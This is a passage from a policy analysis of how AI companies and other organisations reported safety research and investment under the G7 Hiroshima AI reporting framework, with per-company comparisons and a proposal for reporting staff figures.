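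In 6c, Fujitsu said it became a founding member of AI4People, a European AI ethics network, in 2018 and published four reports with it up to 2025. It also took part in AI ethics research with the University of Oxford and the Technical University of Munich, and set up a laboratory with Ochanomizu University in Japan that uses AI to promote gender equality. Fujitsu said it had "invested" in the Oxford and Munich projects but did not say how much.

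Its answer to 6c ends with a paragraph that also appears in Section 1, about supplying five software tools to AKOS, an Italian start-up that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. This looks like an ordinary business deal. Supplying the tools is not research, although they may well make AI safer to use.

In its answer to question 6d, on socio-economic and environmental risks, Fujitsu described "social digital twins", computer models of a city or a population that planners could use to prepare for climate change or an epidemic. The answer doesn't fit the question, because it covers risks that AI might help with and none that AI creates.

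Of the four Japanese companies examined here, only Fujitsu mentioned an AI safety institute. In Section 1 it said it draws on outside experts "such as AISI" to identify risks. This is probably Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, although the British institute uses the same abbreviation. Fujitsu did not say what the institute had done for it, whether they had a formal agreement or whether the institute had tested a Fujitsu system. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave more detail about their work with the British institute.

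### A staff count outside Section 6

Fujitsu also gave two small headcounts that have no equivalent in the American developers' accounts of their safety research. In Section 1, on technical standards, it wrote that two of its people had sat on AI4People's scientific committee since the 2023 financial year and had helped write its white papers. Three of its people sit on the committee that drafts European AI standards for the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. One employee also edits international AI standards for ISO and IEC.

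These figures measure inputs. They are the only counts of a company's own employees among the cases in Section 6 and the passages related to it. OpenAI counted outside testers, Microsoft counted outside fellows, and Amazon counted professors and doctoral students it supported.

At most, the figures show that five or six Fujitsu employees spend some of their time on AI ethics and standards outside the company. Committee members usually have other jobs, and Fujitsu did not say how many hours they spend on committee work. Writing a standard is also closer to governance than to research. The figures don't measure the size of the research teams behind the tools in 6a.

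### NEC's four projects

NEC (2025), an electronics and IT company, listed three research subjects under 6a: test data for detecting bias, systems that detect false information, and a way to find a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements) by checking its output against the original text. Under 6b, it wrote that it invests in misinformation detection and fact checking at its "in-house global laboratories". It did not name a laboratory or give the number of researchers.

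In answer to question 6c, NEC listed six topics, with a project under each. These run from democratic values to disinformation and are the same six, in the same order, as in the OECD's 2024 pilot form. NEC may have reused an answer it had prepared for the pilot, or taken the topics straight from the Code of Conduct.

The six entries in the list cover four pieces of work: a dataset for assessing ethical risks and bias, a tool to detect AI-generated content, privacy technology, and support for fact checking. The dataset is listed three times, under democratic values, the protection of children and harmful bias.

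NEC then pasted the whole list into answers 6d, on reducing socio-economic and environmental risks, and 7a, on increasing the benefits, so the report has 18 entries for four projects. None of the four concerns jobs or the environment, although NEC said in answer 7c that it had developed lightweight generative models with decarbonisation in mind.

NEC's strongest claim about research, in Section 1, is that it ranks among the top companies by number of papers at leading machine-learning conferences between 2000 and 2022. The count covers all of machine learning, and the period ended before the Code of Conduct existed. NEC did not say how many of the papers were about safety.

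The company said that its internal rules on AI governance and the risk information it gives individual customers are confidential. It did not give confidentiality as a reason for leaving figures out of Section 6.

### Preferred Networks and NTT

Preferred Networks trains its own language models, called PLaMo, and designs its own chips. Its answers are much shorter and more candid than Fujitsu's. On question 6b, Preferred Networks (2025) wrote that it was "in the research stage" on content provenance and had not yet done anything specific for its products.

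In answer to question 6a, the company described its quality guidelines for product development, which are governance and not research. It added that it was considering two tests for its models, a dataset called Answer Carefully and BBQ, a benchmark for bias in question answering. Few organisations volunteered anything as informative as this, which shows that a company with its own large model had not yet adopted either test in April 2025.

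The company was less clear about red teaming. In Section 1 it said it was "considering" red-team tests for its language-model products, but in Section 2 it said it conducts them as necessary. Both answers could be true if no product had needed a test yet, or different people may have written them.

In 6c, Preferred Networks listed its seats on committees at four Japanese ministries and agencies, including the communications ministry's group on the G7 reporting framework, which this questionnaire belongs to. In 6d it wrote that it develops low-power AI chips and has ranked first several times in the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency. The ranking is independent evidence of the achievement, though saving electricity also saves the company money.

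Preferred Networks says on its website that it was selected in the first three rounds of GENIAC, a programme that Japan's economy ministry runs with NEDO to strengthen the country's ability to develop generative AI. One result was a version of PLaMo-100B. The company cited that model in its Hiroshima report as an example of openness about training data, but did not mention GENIAC. NEDO therefore supported both disinformation research at Fujitsu and model development at Preferred Networks. Only the Fujitsu research belongs in Section 6, so a search for "state funding for AI" at both companies would mix it with funding for model development.

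The telecommunications group NTT fell between NEC and Preferred Networks. NTT (2025) listed research on reducing hallucinations, controlling inappropriate output, and a system that tracks new methods of cyberattack and adapts to them. It did not mention research in its answer to 6b. It explained that its services generate only text and that a notice inside the text might spoil the user's experience, so it deals with the matter in its service agreements.

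NTT answered question 6d by describing models that handle Japanese well and are a small fraction of the size of GPT-4. Its answer to 7a was nearly the same. Smaller models use less energy, and NTT noted that they also cost less to train and run, but it gave no figures for either saving.

| Field | Fujitsu | NEC | Preferred Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | None | None | None |
| Staff | None in Section 6; two and three employees on outside committees in Section 1 | None | None |
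| Computing power | None | None | None |
| Share of a total | None | None | None |
| Named programmes or outputs | AI4People, NEDO disinformation project, laboratory with Ochanomizu University and others | None, only subjects of research | Four government committees, Green500 ranking; two tests under consideration |
| Period covered | Q2 2025 on the OECD's site; years for several partnerships | Q2 2025 on the OECD's site | Q2 2025 on the OECD's site |
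| Report or link | In the report, with many links | In the report | In the report |

NTT's column would be the same as NEC's, except that its reporting period is the first quarter.

### TELUS Digital: "not applicable", and then a long answer

TELUS Digital, which says it deploys no advanced AI systems, answered "not applicable" to both Section 5 questions on content provenance and to one question on sharing information about incidents. To the second provenance answer, TELUS Digital (2025) added that its product Fuel iX is clearly labelled as an AI system. The company therefore sells AI, and its exemption depends on the word "advanced", which it did not define.

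Question 6a is also about "advanced AI systems", so TELUS Digital could consistently have given the same answer there. Instead it wrote 24 bullet points under six headings. Most describe ordinary data protection and IT security, such as penetration tests, yearly policy reviews and the appointment of data protection officers. Under "Bias and Fairness" it listed data minimisation and anonymisation, which protect privacy but do little to show whether a system treats groups of people equally.

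Only one of the six headings mentions research. The four items under it are a programme for "AI Community Contributors", a data annotation business (labelling data, often to train AI), investment in privacy technology, and a focus on complying with international standards. The first two look like part of what the company sells.

TELUS Digital's wording is strange in places. In 6b, it wrote that it has an office for privacy, data and AI governance "which may oversee related research initiatives", though a company ought to know whether its own office oversees research. Elsewhere it wrote that it "appears to have a comprehensive approach" to risk, and that its policies "likely" serve as a store of best practice. These sentences are too vague to disprove, and they read as if someone, or some software, had summarised internal documents without being able to ask a colleague.

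TELUS Digital answered 6d more plainly, acknowledging that it had no specific research or investment aimed at socio-economic or environmental risks. It then listed five signs of "awareness", including that it has AI divisions in several countries.

### A consultancy and a school

Data Privacy and AI is a German consultancy that advises clients on the EU's AI Act and on standards. Bogen and colleagues put it in their smallest size class, and its nine-page report is the shortest in their table. Data Privacy and AI (2025) wrote much of the report in the first person and said several times that the respondent is not a developer. Many answers begin "I recommend to my clients", so they describe good practice for other organisations.

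In Section 6, the consultancy answered 6a with training courses, testing tools and risk-management software, and marked 6b "not applicable". Its whole answer to 6c, on joint projects and investments in safety research, was that this was "in children's shoes" and "should be more". The first phrase is a literal translation of a German idiom for something in its infancy. For 6d it named management approaches and more training, and it used the same text for 7a.

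The answer to 6c has fewer than ten words and is clearer than TELUS Digital's full page on the same question, because a reader knows at once that there is almost nothing to report. Data Privacy and AI was just as direct about watermarks and labels. It wrote in its published report that it did not use them yet, and asked, "How can we find the standards?"

| Field | TELUS Digital | Data Privacy and AI |
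|---|---|---|
| Money | None | None |
| Staff | None | None |
| Computing power | None | None |
| Share of a total | None | None |
| Named programmes or outputs | AI Community Contributors, Data Annotation Solutions, a security tool called SAFE | None, only management methods and standards |
| Period covered | Q2 2025 on the OECD's site | Q2 2025 on the OECD's site |
| Report or link | In the report | In the report |

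Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea is even less like the developers the G7 had in mind. Its report (Fayston Preparatory School, 2025) is also written in the first person. The author had devised a classification of AI risks for schools, which covers ethical risks such as bias, operational risks such as misuse, and systemic risks such as governance failures. The author counts a risk as "unreasonable" if it unacceptably threatens students' safety, the school's credibility or public trust.

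### Safety research without a model

An organisation that trains no models can't study how to train them more safely, and it usually can't look inside the models it uses. It can still spend time and money on safety, and the three reports suggest what that work might include.

The consultancy reported training and testing tools, which cost money and help its clients use AI more carefully. But they produce no knowledge that anyone else could use, so "research" describes them poorly. The word describes TELUS Digital's security routines even less well, because a firm that handles customers' data would need most of them even if it had no AI.

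The school's case is more promising. Developers know little about how a particular group of 14-year-olds uses a chatbot for homework. Suppose a teacher spent two hours a week for a school year recording when the chatbot gave pupils wrong or unsuitable answers, and the school published the results. That would be safety research under any reasonable reading of the Code, which names children among the groups that research should protect. The input would be about 80 hours of the teacher's time. A classification of risks is a useful first step towards such a study, but it is not yet a finding about any system.

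A small organisation would find it easier than Microsoft to state the share of its resources that goes to safety, but that share could look absurd next to a developer's. For example, a consultant who works alone and spends one day a week testing chatbots devotes 20% of the firm's staff time to safety, the same percentage that OpenAI once promised its superalignment team in computing power.

### What the split by role changed

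Respondents to the 2026 questionnaire may tick more than one of its three roles: model developer, application developer and deployer. The OECD defines model developers as organisations that "design, build, and train AI models", including by choosing training data and model architecture.

Fujitsu, NEC, NTT, Data Privacy and AI and Fayston all have 2026 reports in the OECD's register. Preferred Networks and TELUS Digital do not, although TELUS, the telecommunications company to which TELUS Digital belongs, reported in both years under its own name. The register lists no roles or ticked boxes, but the organisations' 2025 answers suggest where each would fall:

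| Organisation | 2026 report | Role that its 2025 answers suggest | Does the OECD recommend question 28 for that role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Q3 | Application developer, probably also model developer | Yes |
| NEC | Q3 | Model developer and application developer | Yes |
| NTT | Q2 | Model developer, application developer and deployer | Yes |
| Preferred Networks | None | Model developer and application developer | Yes |
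| TELUS Digital | None | Application developer | Yes |
| Data Privacy and AI | Q3 | Deployer at most | No |
| Fayston Preparatory School | Q2 | Deployer | No |

The split by role helps the last two most. In 2025 the consultancy had to write something under a question about the robustness of advanced AI systems, so it described training courses. Under the new form it could tick "Not applicable" for question 28, on research areas, and a reader who checked its role would see why. The same answer would be harder to explain from a model developer. In the first round, readers had to work out an organisation's role from remarks scattered through its report.

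The new form would have made it harder for TELUS Digital to rely on the word "advanced". The OECD defines model developers by what they do, however advanced their systems are, and a firm with its own AI product is presumably an application developer.

NTT's answers show why the OECD lets respondents choose several roles. In one answer, NTT described how it filters data for the language models it provides. In another, it said that its systems use existing foundation models, which it does not train further. Both can be true of different products in a large group. But if NTT selects all three roles, readers still can't tell which role a given answer refers to, so separating the roles adds little.

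Organisations also choose their own role. A company that trains models could tick only "deployer", and the question on safety research would then not be among those recommended for it. There is no sign that any organisation has done this, and a well-known developer would be unwise to do so.

The checkboxes would change the Japanese companies' answers more than the roles would. NEC's list would lose most of its repetition because the new form has fewer overlapping questions. Its bias dataset would fit under "Data quality and representativeness" and its fact checking under "Information integrity", but its privacy work would have no obvious box.

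Readers could miss Fujitsu's disinformation project. The new follow-up question on provenance research seems to apply only to organisations that use labels or watermarks, and Fujitsu said in 2025 that it used neither, so it might never reach that question. The project would still justify a tick for "Information integrity", but Fujitsu would have to use 28.A to tell readers that NEDO had chosen the company for the work.

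## Whether the answers can be compared

Comparison was one of the reporting framework's purposes from the start. Business at OECD, which speaks for companies at the OECD, gave the aim as "transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures" in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025). That aim is hard to meet for safety research. To compare what two companies invest in it, a reader needs a figure from each, and both companies must mean roughly the same thing by "safety research".

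### Eleven organisations side by side

The table covers only Section 6 of the 2025 reports, plus answer 5b in OpenAI's report, which OpenAI referred readers to twice in Section 6.

| Organisation | Money | Staff | Computing power | Share of a total | Named programmes or outputs | Period covered | Report or link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | None | None | None | None, only titles of web sections | Q2 2025 | Link |
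| OpenAI | $2 million for AI education, with Microsoft | None | None | None | Red Teaming Network, C2PA and others | Q2 2025 | Report |
| Google | None | None | None | None | AI Safety Fund, SynthID Text and others | Q2 2025 | Report |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits; $1 billion in Kenya, with G42 | 24 outside fellows | Only as the value of credits | None | AI & Society network, Fairlearn and many others | Q2 2025 | Report |
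| Amazon | $20 million with the NSF; $5 million in credits; £5 million; about $1 million | 70 faculty members and 65 PhD fellowships it supported | Only as the value of credits | None | Alignment Project, University Hubs and others | Q4 2025 | Mostly report |
| Fujitsu | None | None | None | None | AI4People, NEDO project and others | Q2 2025 | Report |
| NEC | None | None | None | None | None, only subjects | Q2 2025 | Report |
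| NTT | None | None | None | None | None, only subjects | Q1 2025 | Report |
| Preferred Networks | None | None | None | None | Government committees, Green500 | Q2 2025 | Report |
| TELUS Digital | None | None | None | None | AI Community Contributors, SAFE and others | Q2 2025 | Report |
| Data Privacy and AI | None | None | None | None | None, only methods and standards | Q2 2025 | Report |

The first four fields make 44 cells across the 11 organisations, and only five contain an input figure. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon give figures for money, and Microsoft and Amazon also give figures for staff. None of the five figures measures the company's own safety research.

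The share column is empty for every organisation. No organisation gave a number of chips or computing hours, or the size of a safety team. The period column is filled only because the OECD's register assigns each report to a quarter. Amazon gave a three-year period for its fairness funding, but no organisation gave a period for its answer as a whole.

The organisations differ most in the programmes they name. Seven named at least one in Section 6 and four named none. But an item missing from Section 6 is weak evidence that the company doesn't do the work. Anthropic named its research teams only on the linked page, and Google left its interpretability team out of its answer. Ranking companies' commitment by the programmes they named would put TELUS Digital, whose list includes a data annotation business, above Anthropic, and OpenAI above Google on interpretability.

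A few narrow comparisons are possible. Four of the five American developers described their part in C2PA, the provenance coalition. Readers can compare these answers because they describe the same outside body, which can confirm or correct them. Answers about safety staff can't be checked this way, because no outside body keeps a list of the people who work on safety inside each company.

### What three studies found

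Three teams, from the OECD, Japanese universities and two American institutions, studied the first round of reports. None set out to measure safety investment, but all three found the answers hard to compare.

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), an OECD working paper published on 25 September, describes what 20 organisations reported in each of the seven sections. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the page where organisations submit their reports, gives the number as 25, but the last of these reports came in after the paper was published.

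The sixth of ten findings in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the paper, is that research and investment in AI safety "are growing". The summary says that organisations put resources into cybersecurity, bias detection and fairness evaluation, often through internal research, open-source work and partnerships. In an earlier post on the first 19 reports, the OECD wrote that organisations were "increasingly investing" in safety research.

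Neither summary gives a figure or a baseline to support the claim that investment grew. A company would have to report its investment at two dates to show growth, but this was the first round of reporting, and none of the reports in the table gives a company's total for even one date. Investment may well have grown in 2025, as AI companies were expanding quickly, but the reports could show at most that companies had started new programmes, which could have replaced old ones. Even if the OECD's sentence is true, safety could have lost priority, because spending on it could have grown more slowly than the companies' other activities.

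The OECD's findings on topics are more reliable. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications contrasts large and small organisations in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new respondents that draws on the reports and the OECD's paper. The large technology companies cover many subjects, such as robustness, fairness, red teaming, provenance and interpretability, while smaller organisations tend to concentrate on particular uses of AI and the risks of their own sector. Readers can check this comparison against the reports.

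Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed respondents at 11 of the first 19 organisations in April and May 2025 for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), a University of Tokyo working paper. Seven of the organisations were Japanese and four were American (Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google). Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, usually with the person who had drafted the report. Interviewees spoke anonymously and as individuals. On 3 June the researchers presented their results at a meeting with most of the interviewees, government officials and academics.

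The interviewees had written for five different audiences: international bodies, national policymakers, business customers, the general public and their own staff. Many said that the intent of some questions was unclear and that they didn't know how much detail to give. Some weren't sure whether to describe a particular model or the policies of the whole company. The researchers also noticed that "safety", "quality" and "transparency" often meant slightly different things in different reports, so two companies that report the same investment in safety may be counting different kinds of work.

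Eight organisations did not take part in the study, including Anthropic and all the smallest ones. The published sample questions cover usefulness, verification, incentives and audience, but not research spending, so the study can explain vague answers in general better than those in Section 6.

Bogen and colleagues, whose Brookings study appeared in January 2026, had the widest range of evidence. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society groups, and large developers and deployers. They found survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail. The survey therefore shows how an interested public sees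 the framework, and the counts from the reports themselves are more useful for comparison:

| Feature | First 24 reports |
|---|---|
| Length | 9 to 60 pages |
| Extensive links to outside pages | About a third |
| References to the organisation's own earlier answers in place of a full one | About a third |
| "Not applicable" for multiple questions | Several |
| Describes company-wide practices | 13 |
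| Combines company-wide policies with specific models | 10 |
| Mostly about a specific model | 1 |
| Written mainly as a developer | 8 |
| Written mainly as a deployer | 6 |
| Written from a mixed or other perspective | 10 |

The difference between company-wide and mixed reports matters a good deal when comparing investment. If one company reported the cost of all its safety research and another reported only the cost of testing its latest model, the second figure would be smaller even if both spent the same in total. Amazon's report mixes company-wide and model-specific information, since it focuses on the Nova models but lists general university grants in 6a.

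Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations didn't distinguish clearly between what they already did and what they planned. Few supported their descriptions with numbers such as error rates or benchmark results. Developers of large models face the closest public scrutiny and have the most capacity to answer in detail, but the study concluded that they "may paradoxically provide less granular information" and direct readers to documents they manage themselves.

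Google, Microsoft and Amazon give unrestricted donations to Brookings, and Joshua Meltzer, one of the study's ten authors, had joined Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. According to the study, donations did not influence its findings. Its criticism of large developers is strong enough to make that believable, but readers should know of the connection when reading its remarks on how much detail the OECD can reasonably ask for.

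### Why the answers are vague

Six explanations come up in these studies or follow from the framework's rules. The evidence is strongest for how the OECD words its questions. It is also good for differences in the supply chain, but only for some organisations.

Bogen and colleagues point out that many questions asked whether an organisation does something, and that companies replied in general terms. OpenAI's answer fits this pattern. It left out the size of three grant programmes that it had already announced, and it probably would have included the amounts if the form had asked for them. But the wording can't fully explain the general answers, because the form left room for figures and Amazon answered the same question with four sums of money.

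The effort involved probably explains part of the difference. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had mostly rearranged information that was already public, while others had to gather new data. Several Japanese companies found it difficult to coordinate with their internal departments. In a later handbook for respondents, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) provide a worksheet that organisations can complete from existing materials. This is sensible for a busy compliance team, but existing materials often include the amount of a grant and usually leave out the number of safety researchers. Respondents who rely on them will tend to report grants and omit staff, which is the pattern in the table.

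A firm's position in the supply chain explains the answers of smaller firms and of those that build on other companies' models. According to Bogen and colleagues, such firms often find questions about research and investment hard to answer because the information is spread among clients, partners and departments. The consultancy Data Privacy and AI had almost no research to report. But this doesn't explain the answers of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which train their own models, or of NEC and Preferred Networks, which do so on a smaller scale.

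The ban on confidential content can explain at most some of the missing figures. It can't explain why a company left out figures it had already published. It could explain missing headcounts and computing budgets, which many companies treat as proprietary, but there is little direct evidence for this. Even NEC, which kept some other information confidential, did not give that reason for leaving out figures. Slides from the Ema Lab, University of Tokyo (2025) mention that disclosure can be sensitive for companies that sell to other businesses, but that remark is about clients, not research spending.

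Competition could discourage a company from publishing the size of its safety team, either because rivals might learn something from it or because the company might look bad next to a competitor with a larger team. Bogen and colleagues lean towards the second explanation when they write that companies may resist stronger comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. They also write that the style of the large developers' reports is "likely" due to competitive position and exposure to regulation. Google DeepMind's safety team has published its growth rates but not its size, which is consistent with either concern about competitors or a habit of sharing good news.

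Legal exposure has the least evidence as a reason to avoid numbers. It is plausible that a cautious lawyer would prefer a description, because organisations attest that their reports are accurate and a regulator or an investor could prove a number wrong far more easily. But no interviewee in the Tokyo paper gives this reason, and the Brookings study offers only the remark on regulation. OpenAI's trouble over its promise of a fifth of its computing power for superalignment came from a departing team leader and journalists, not from a court.

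The OECD has never asked companies for a research figure, so none of this evidence shows whether they would refuse to give one. Adding an optional question would show which explanation matters most. If most developers answered it, the wording of the existing questions would have been the main obstacle, but if they all left it blank, competition, confidentiality or legal caution would look much more important.

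### The proposal to ask for numbers

Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measurements to the framework, to make organisations easier to compare and to help companies see what they gain from taking part. They don't say what the OECD should measure, but their complaint about missing error rates and benchmark results suggests that they mainly have the performance of safeguards in mind. Their seven sample sub-questions for the section on risk identification all concern explanations, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams, rather than amounts.

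The OECD needs figures on resources, such as headcounts, to know whether companies prioritise safety research, as Action 8 calls on them to do. These figures don't show how good the research is. Error rates show how well a safeguard works, but two companies can compare them only if they run the same test.

An optional set of questions for model developers could be quite short:

1. How many full-time equivalents worked on safety research in your last financial year, in each area that you ticked in question 28? Count each person's time only once.
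2. How many full-time equivalents worked on research and development of all kinds in the same year?
3. Which activities did you include, and which related activities did you leave out?

Staff numbers are a better starting point than spending because it is less clear what counts as spending. The Japanese ministry's guide, in its advice on question 6a, lists grants, tool development, open-source releases and the construction of data centres as examples of investment. A single data centre can cost more than any safety team, so a company that counted the one where its researchers run experiments could appear to spend a hundred times as much for the same work as a company that counted only salaries. Full-time equivalents are less open to such differences, although they leave out the computing power that the researchers use.

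The guide also shows why respondents are unlikely to give figures unless a question asks for them. For 6a, the ministry suggests that they describe their research themes, how they pursue them, and how the results feed into development. For 6c, it suggests naming partners, topics and the form of the collaboration. It doesn't suggest giving an amount, a headcount or a share for any of the four questions. Since the ministry based its advice on the first round, new respondents who follow it will write answers much like the old ones.

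### Two firms with the same share

Even if the OECD did ask for a percentage, comparing the answers could be misleading. Suppose two developers, Cedar and Elm, both report that 10% of their employees work on safety. Cedar counts its content moderators (people who decide what users may post or generate), security engineers and alignment researchers. Elm has people in all three roles but counts only its alignment researchers, so its figure would be higher than 10% if it counted the way Cedar does.

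| | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1,000 | 200 |
| Alignment researchers | 10 | 20 |
| Security engineers | 30 | 8 |
| Content moderators | 60 | 12 |
| Share that the company reports | 10% | 10% |
| Share under Elm's definition | 1% | 10% |
| Share under Cedar's definition | 10% | 20% |

Elm devotes a larger share of its people to safety than Cedar when the same definition is applied to both, even though their reports give equal percentages. Elm's share is ten times Cedar's if only alignment counts and twice Cedar's if all three roles count.

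Neither company has lied. Cedar can argue that moderation and security both reduce risk, and that in the second half of Action 8 the G7 asks organisations to prioritise investment in measures that do so. Elm can reply that the first half is about research, and that moderators apply rules rather than do research. The G7 didn't settle which reading is right, and the OECD's questions cover research and investment together.

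The percentage also depends on which total a company uses. If 80 of Elm's 200 employees do research, it could report that 25% of its research staff work on alignment. Elm could therefore answer 10%, 20% or 25% for the same workforce in the same year.

Trends can also mislead. Suppose Cedar hires 50 more moderators the following year and changes nothing else. Its reported share of safety staff would rise from 10% to about 14% (150 of 1,050 employees). The share of alignment researchers would fall slightly below 1%, yet Cedar could truthfully announce that it had increased its commitment to safety by two-fifths.

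A common definition would solve this, but companies would argue about it for years. A breakdown would avoid most of the argument. If Cedar and Elm each reported the first four rows of the table, readers who care about severe risks could look at the number of alignment researchers, and readers who care about platform abuse could add the moderators. The OECD wouldn't have to choose between the companies' definitions. But each company would have to report four numbers instead of one, and would still have to decide where to count people whose work falls under two headings.

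### Objections and replies

The most practical worry is that organisations would stop taking part, since the framework is voluntary. According to Bogen and colleagues, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed its design submitted a report in the first round. They warn that requiring too much detail could discourage small firms in particular.

An optional question put only to model developers would address much of this concern, because consultancies and schools would not have to consider it. Version 2.0 already sorts respondents by role. It also has an optional line on the staff time and money spent on compliance, so the OECD can learn from the 2026 reports how many organisations will provide an optional figure.

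Companies with impressive figures are more likely to answer optional questions, so the average of the published figures would be higher than the true average. Readers would still learn more from a blank than from the present form, because they would know that the company had seen the question and chosen not to answer.

The second objection concerns definitions, and Cedar and Elm show that it has merit. Ema and colleagues plan to introduce a glossary, and the OECD's summary also recommends one. A glossary would help with terms such as "red teaming", on which specialists largely agree, but less with "safety research", where the disagreement is partly about what matters. A breakdown and a list of what each company included would help more, because readers could see the disagreement and adjust their calculations for it.

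Participants object most strongly to scores and rankings. When Ema and colleagues presented a set of criteria and a sample ranking at the June 2025 meeting, some participants protested. The researchers concluded that simplistic rankings could weaken the incentive to report, and that readers should give companies credit for transparency when they report. According to the Ema Lab's slides, however, companies object to rankings that ignore differences in business model. The OECD reports that participants objected strongly, saying that ranking "could penalise honesty".

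Preferred Networks admitted that it had not yet adopted two tests for its models, and a crude scoring system would have ranked it below a company that said nothing. Companies will stop giving honest answers if those answers lower their scores.

Ema and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people try to do well on it. Cedar could raise its share by renaming its customer support team "user safety". Requiring a breakdown would make this harder, though not impossible, because Cedar would have to list the team under a heading, and readers could ask what it does.

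These are good arguments against a league table but weaker ones against publishing the numbers. Companies disclose revenue and headcount in their annual reports without the accounting authorities ranking them. The OECD summary that records the objection to rankings also says preparing a report helps organisations benchmark themselves against their peers. It is hard to see how a company could do this for safety staffing if none of its peers disclose theirs.

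The participants have a point that the OECD can't fully answer. Once the numbers are public, anyone can rank them, whatever the OECD intends. But outside raters don't depend on the OECD. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes a safety index of AI companies, sends them its own questionnaire. A company that refuses to give figures to the OECD may still be ranked on the basis of whatever else the rater could find.

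These disputes reflect a disagreement about what the reports are for. If they are meant to help companies learn from each other, numbers add little, because a safety team learns more from a description of a rival's testing method than from the number of people who use it. But outsiders can't check whether companies keep the Code's commitments under Action 8 without numbers, so the reports need them if that is their purpose. Bogen and colleagues criticise the framework for not explaining how reporting is supposed to lead to safer AI. Until the G7 and the OECD choose a purpose, respondents can reasonably assume the one that requires less of them.

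### What the 2026 checkboxes can compare

The checkboxes improve the comparison of topics to some extent and don't improve the comparison of resources at all.

Participants had asked for structured answers, which do make the reports easier to compare. In 2025, companies chose which research areas to mention, so readers couldn't tell whether a company had neglected an area or forgotten to mention it. Question 28 shows every respondent the same eight areas, so if Google leaves "Explainability or interpretability" unticked, the omission is more likely to be deliberate. Tick boxes also remove differences in length between companies' answers.

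However, the boxes may not distinguish between the large developers. Based on their 2025 answers to Section 6, Microsoft could have ticked all eight areas, OpenAI six and Google five. Those gaps mostly reflect how thoroughly each company wrote its answer, and all three could probably tick every box truthfully if given the list. The question would then be useless for comparing them, though it may still separate them from smaller firms that work on only one or two areas.

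The new form also makes it harder to compare the two rounds. The 16 organisations that reported in both years are the best group for tracking change. But the OECD removed fairness from the list and added system performance, so a company that wrote about fairness in 2025 and has no fairness tick in 2026 may not have changed what it does.

Answers about resources can improve only in 28.A, the written description. Readers can compare the figures companies add there only if the companies chose the same unit, period and definition. Amazon and Microsoft each reported $20 million in 2025, but the two sums differ in who paid, in what form and for what.

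The OECD plans to use the reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next analytical review. It can count the ticks to show how many organisations work on each topic, as it has already done for practices on AI agents. It could also count how many of the 16 repeat reporters describe a new programme. But the ticks in question 28 don't show how much organisations invest, so if the review again finds that investment in safety is growing, the OECD will need evidence from outside that question.
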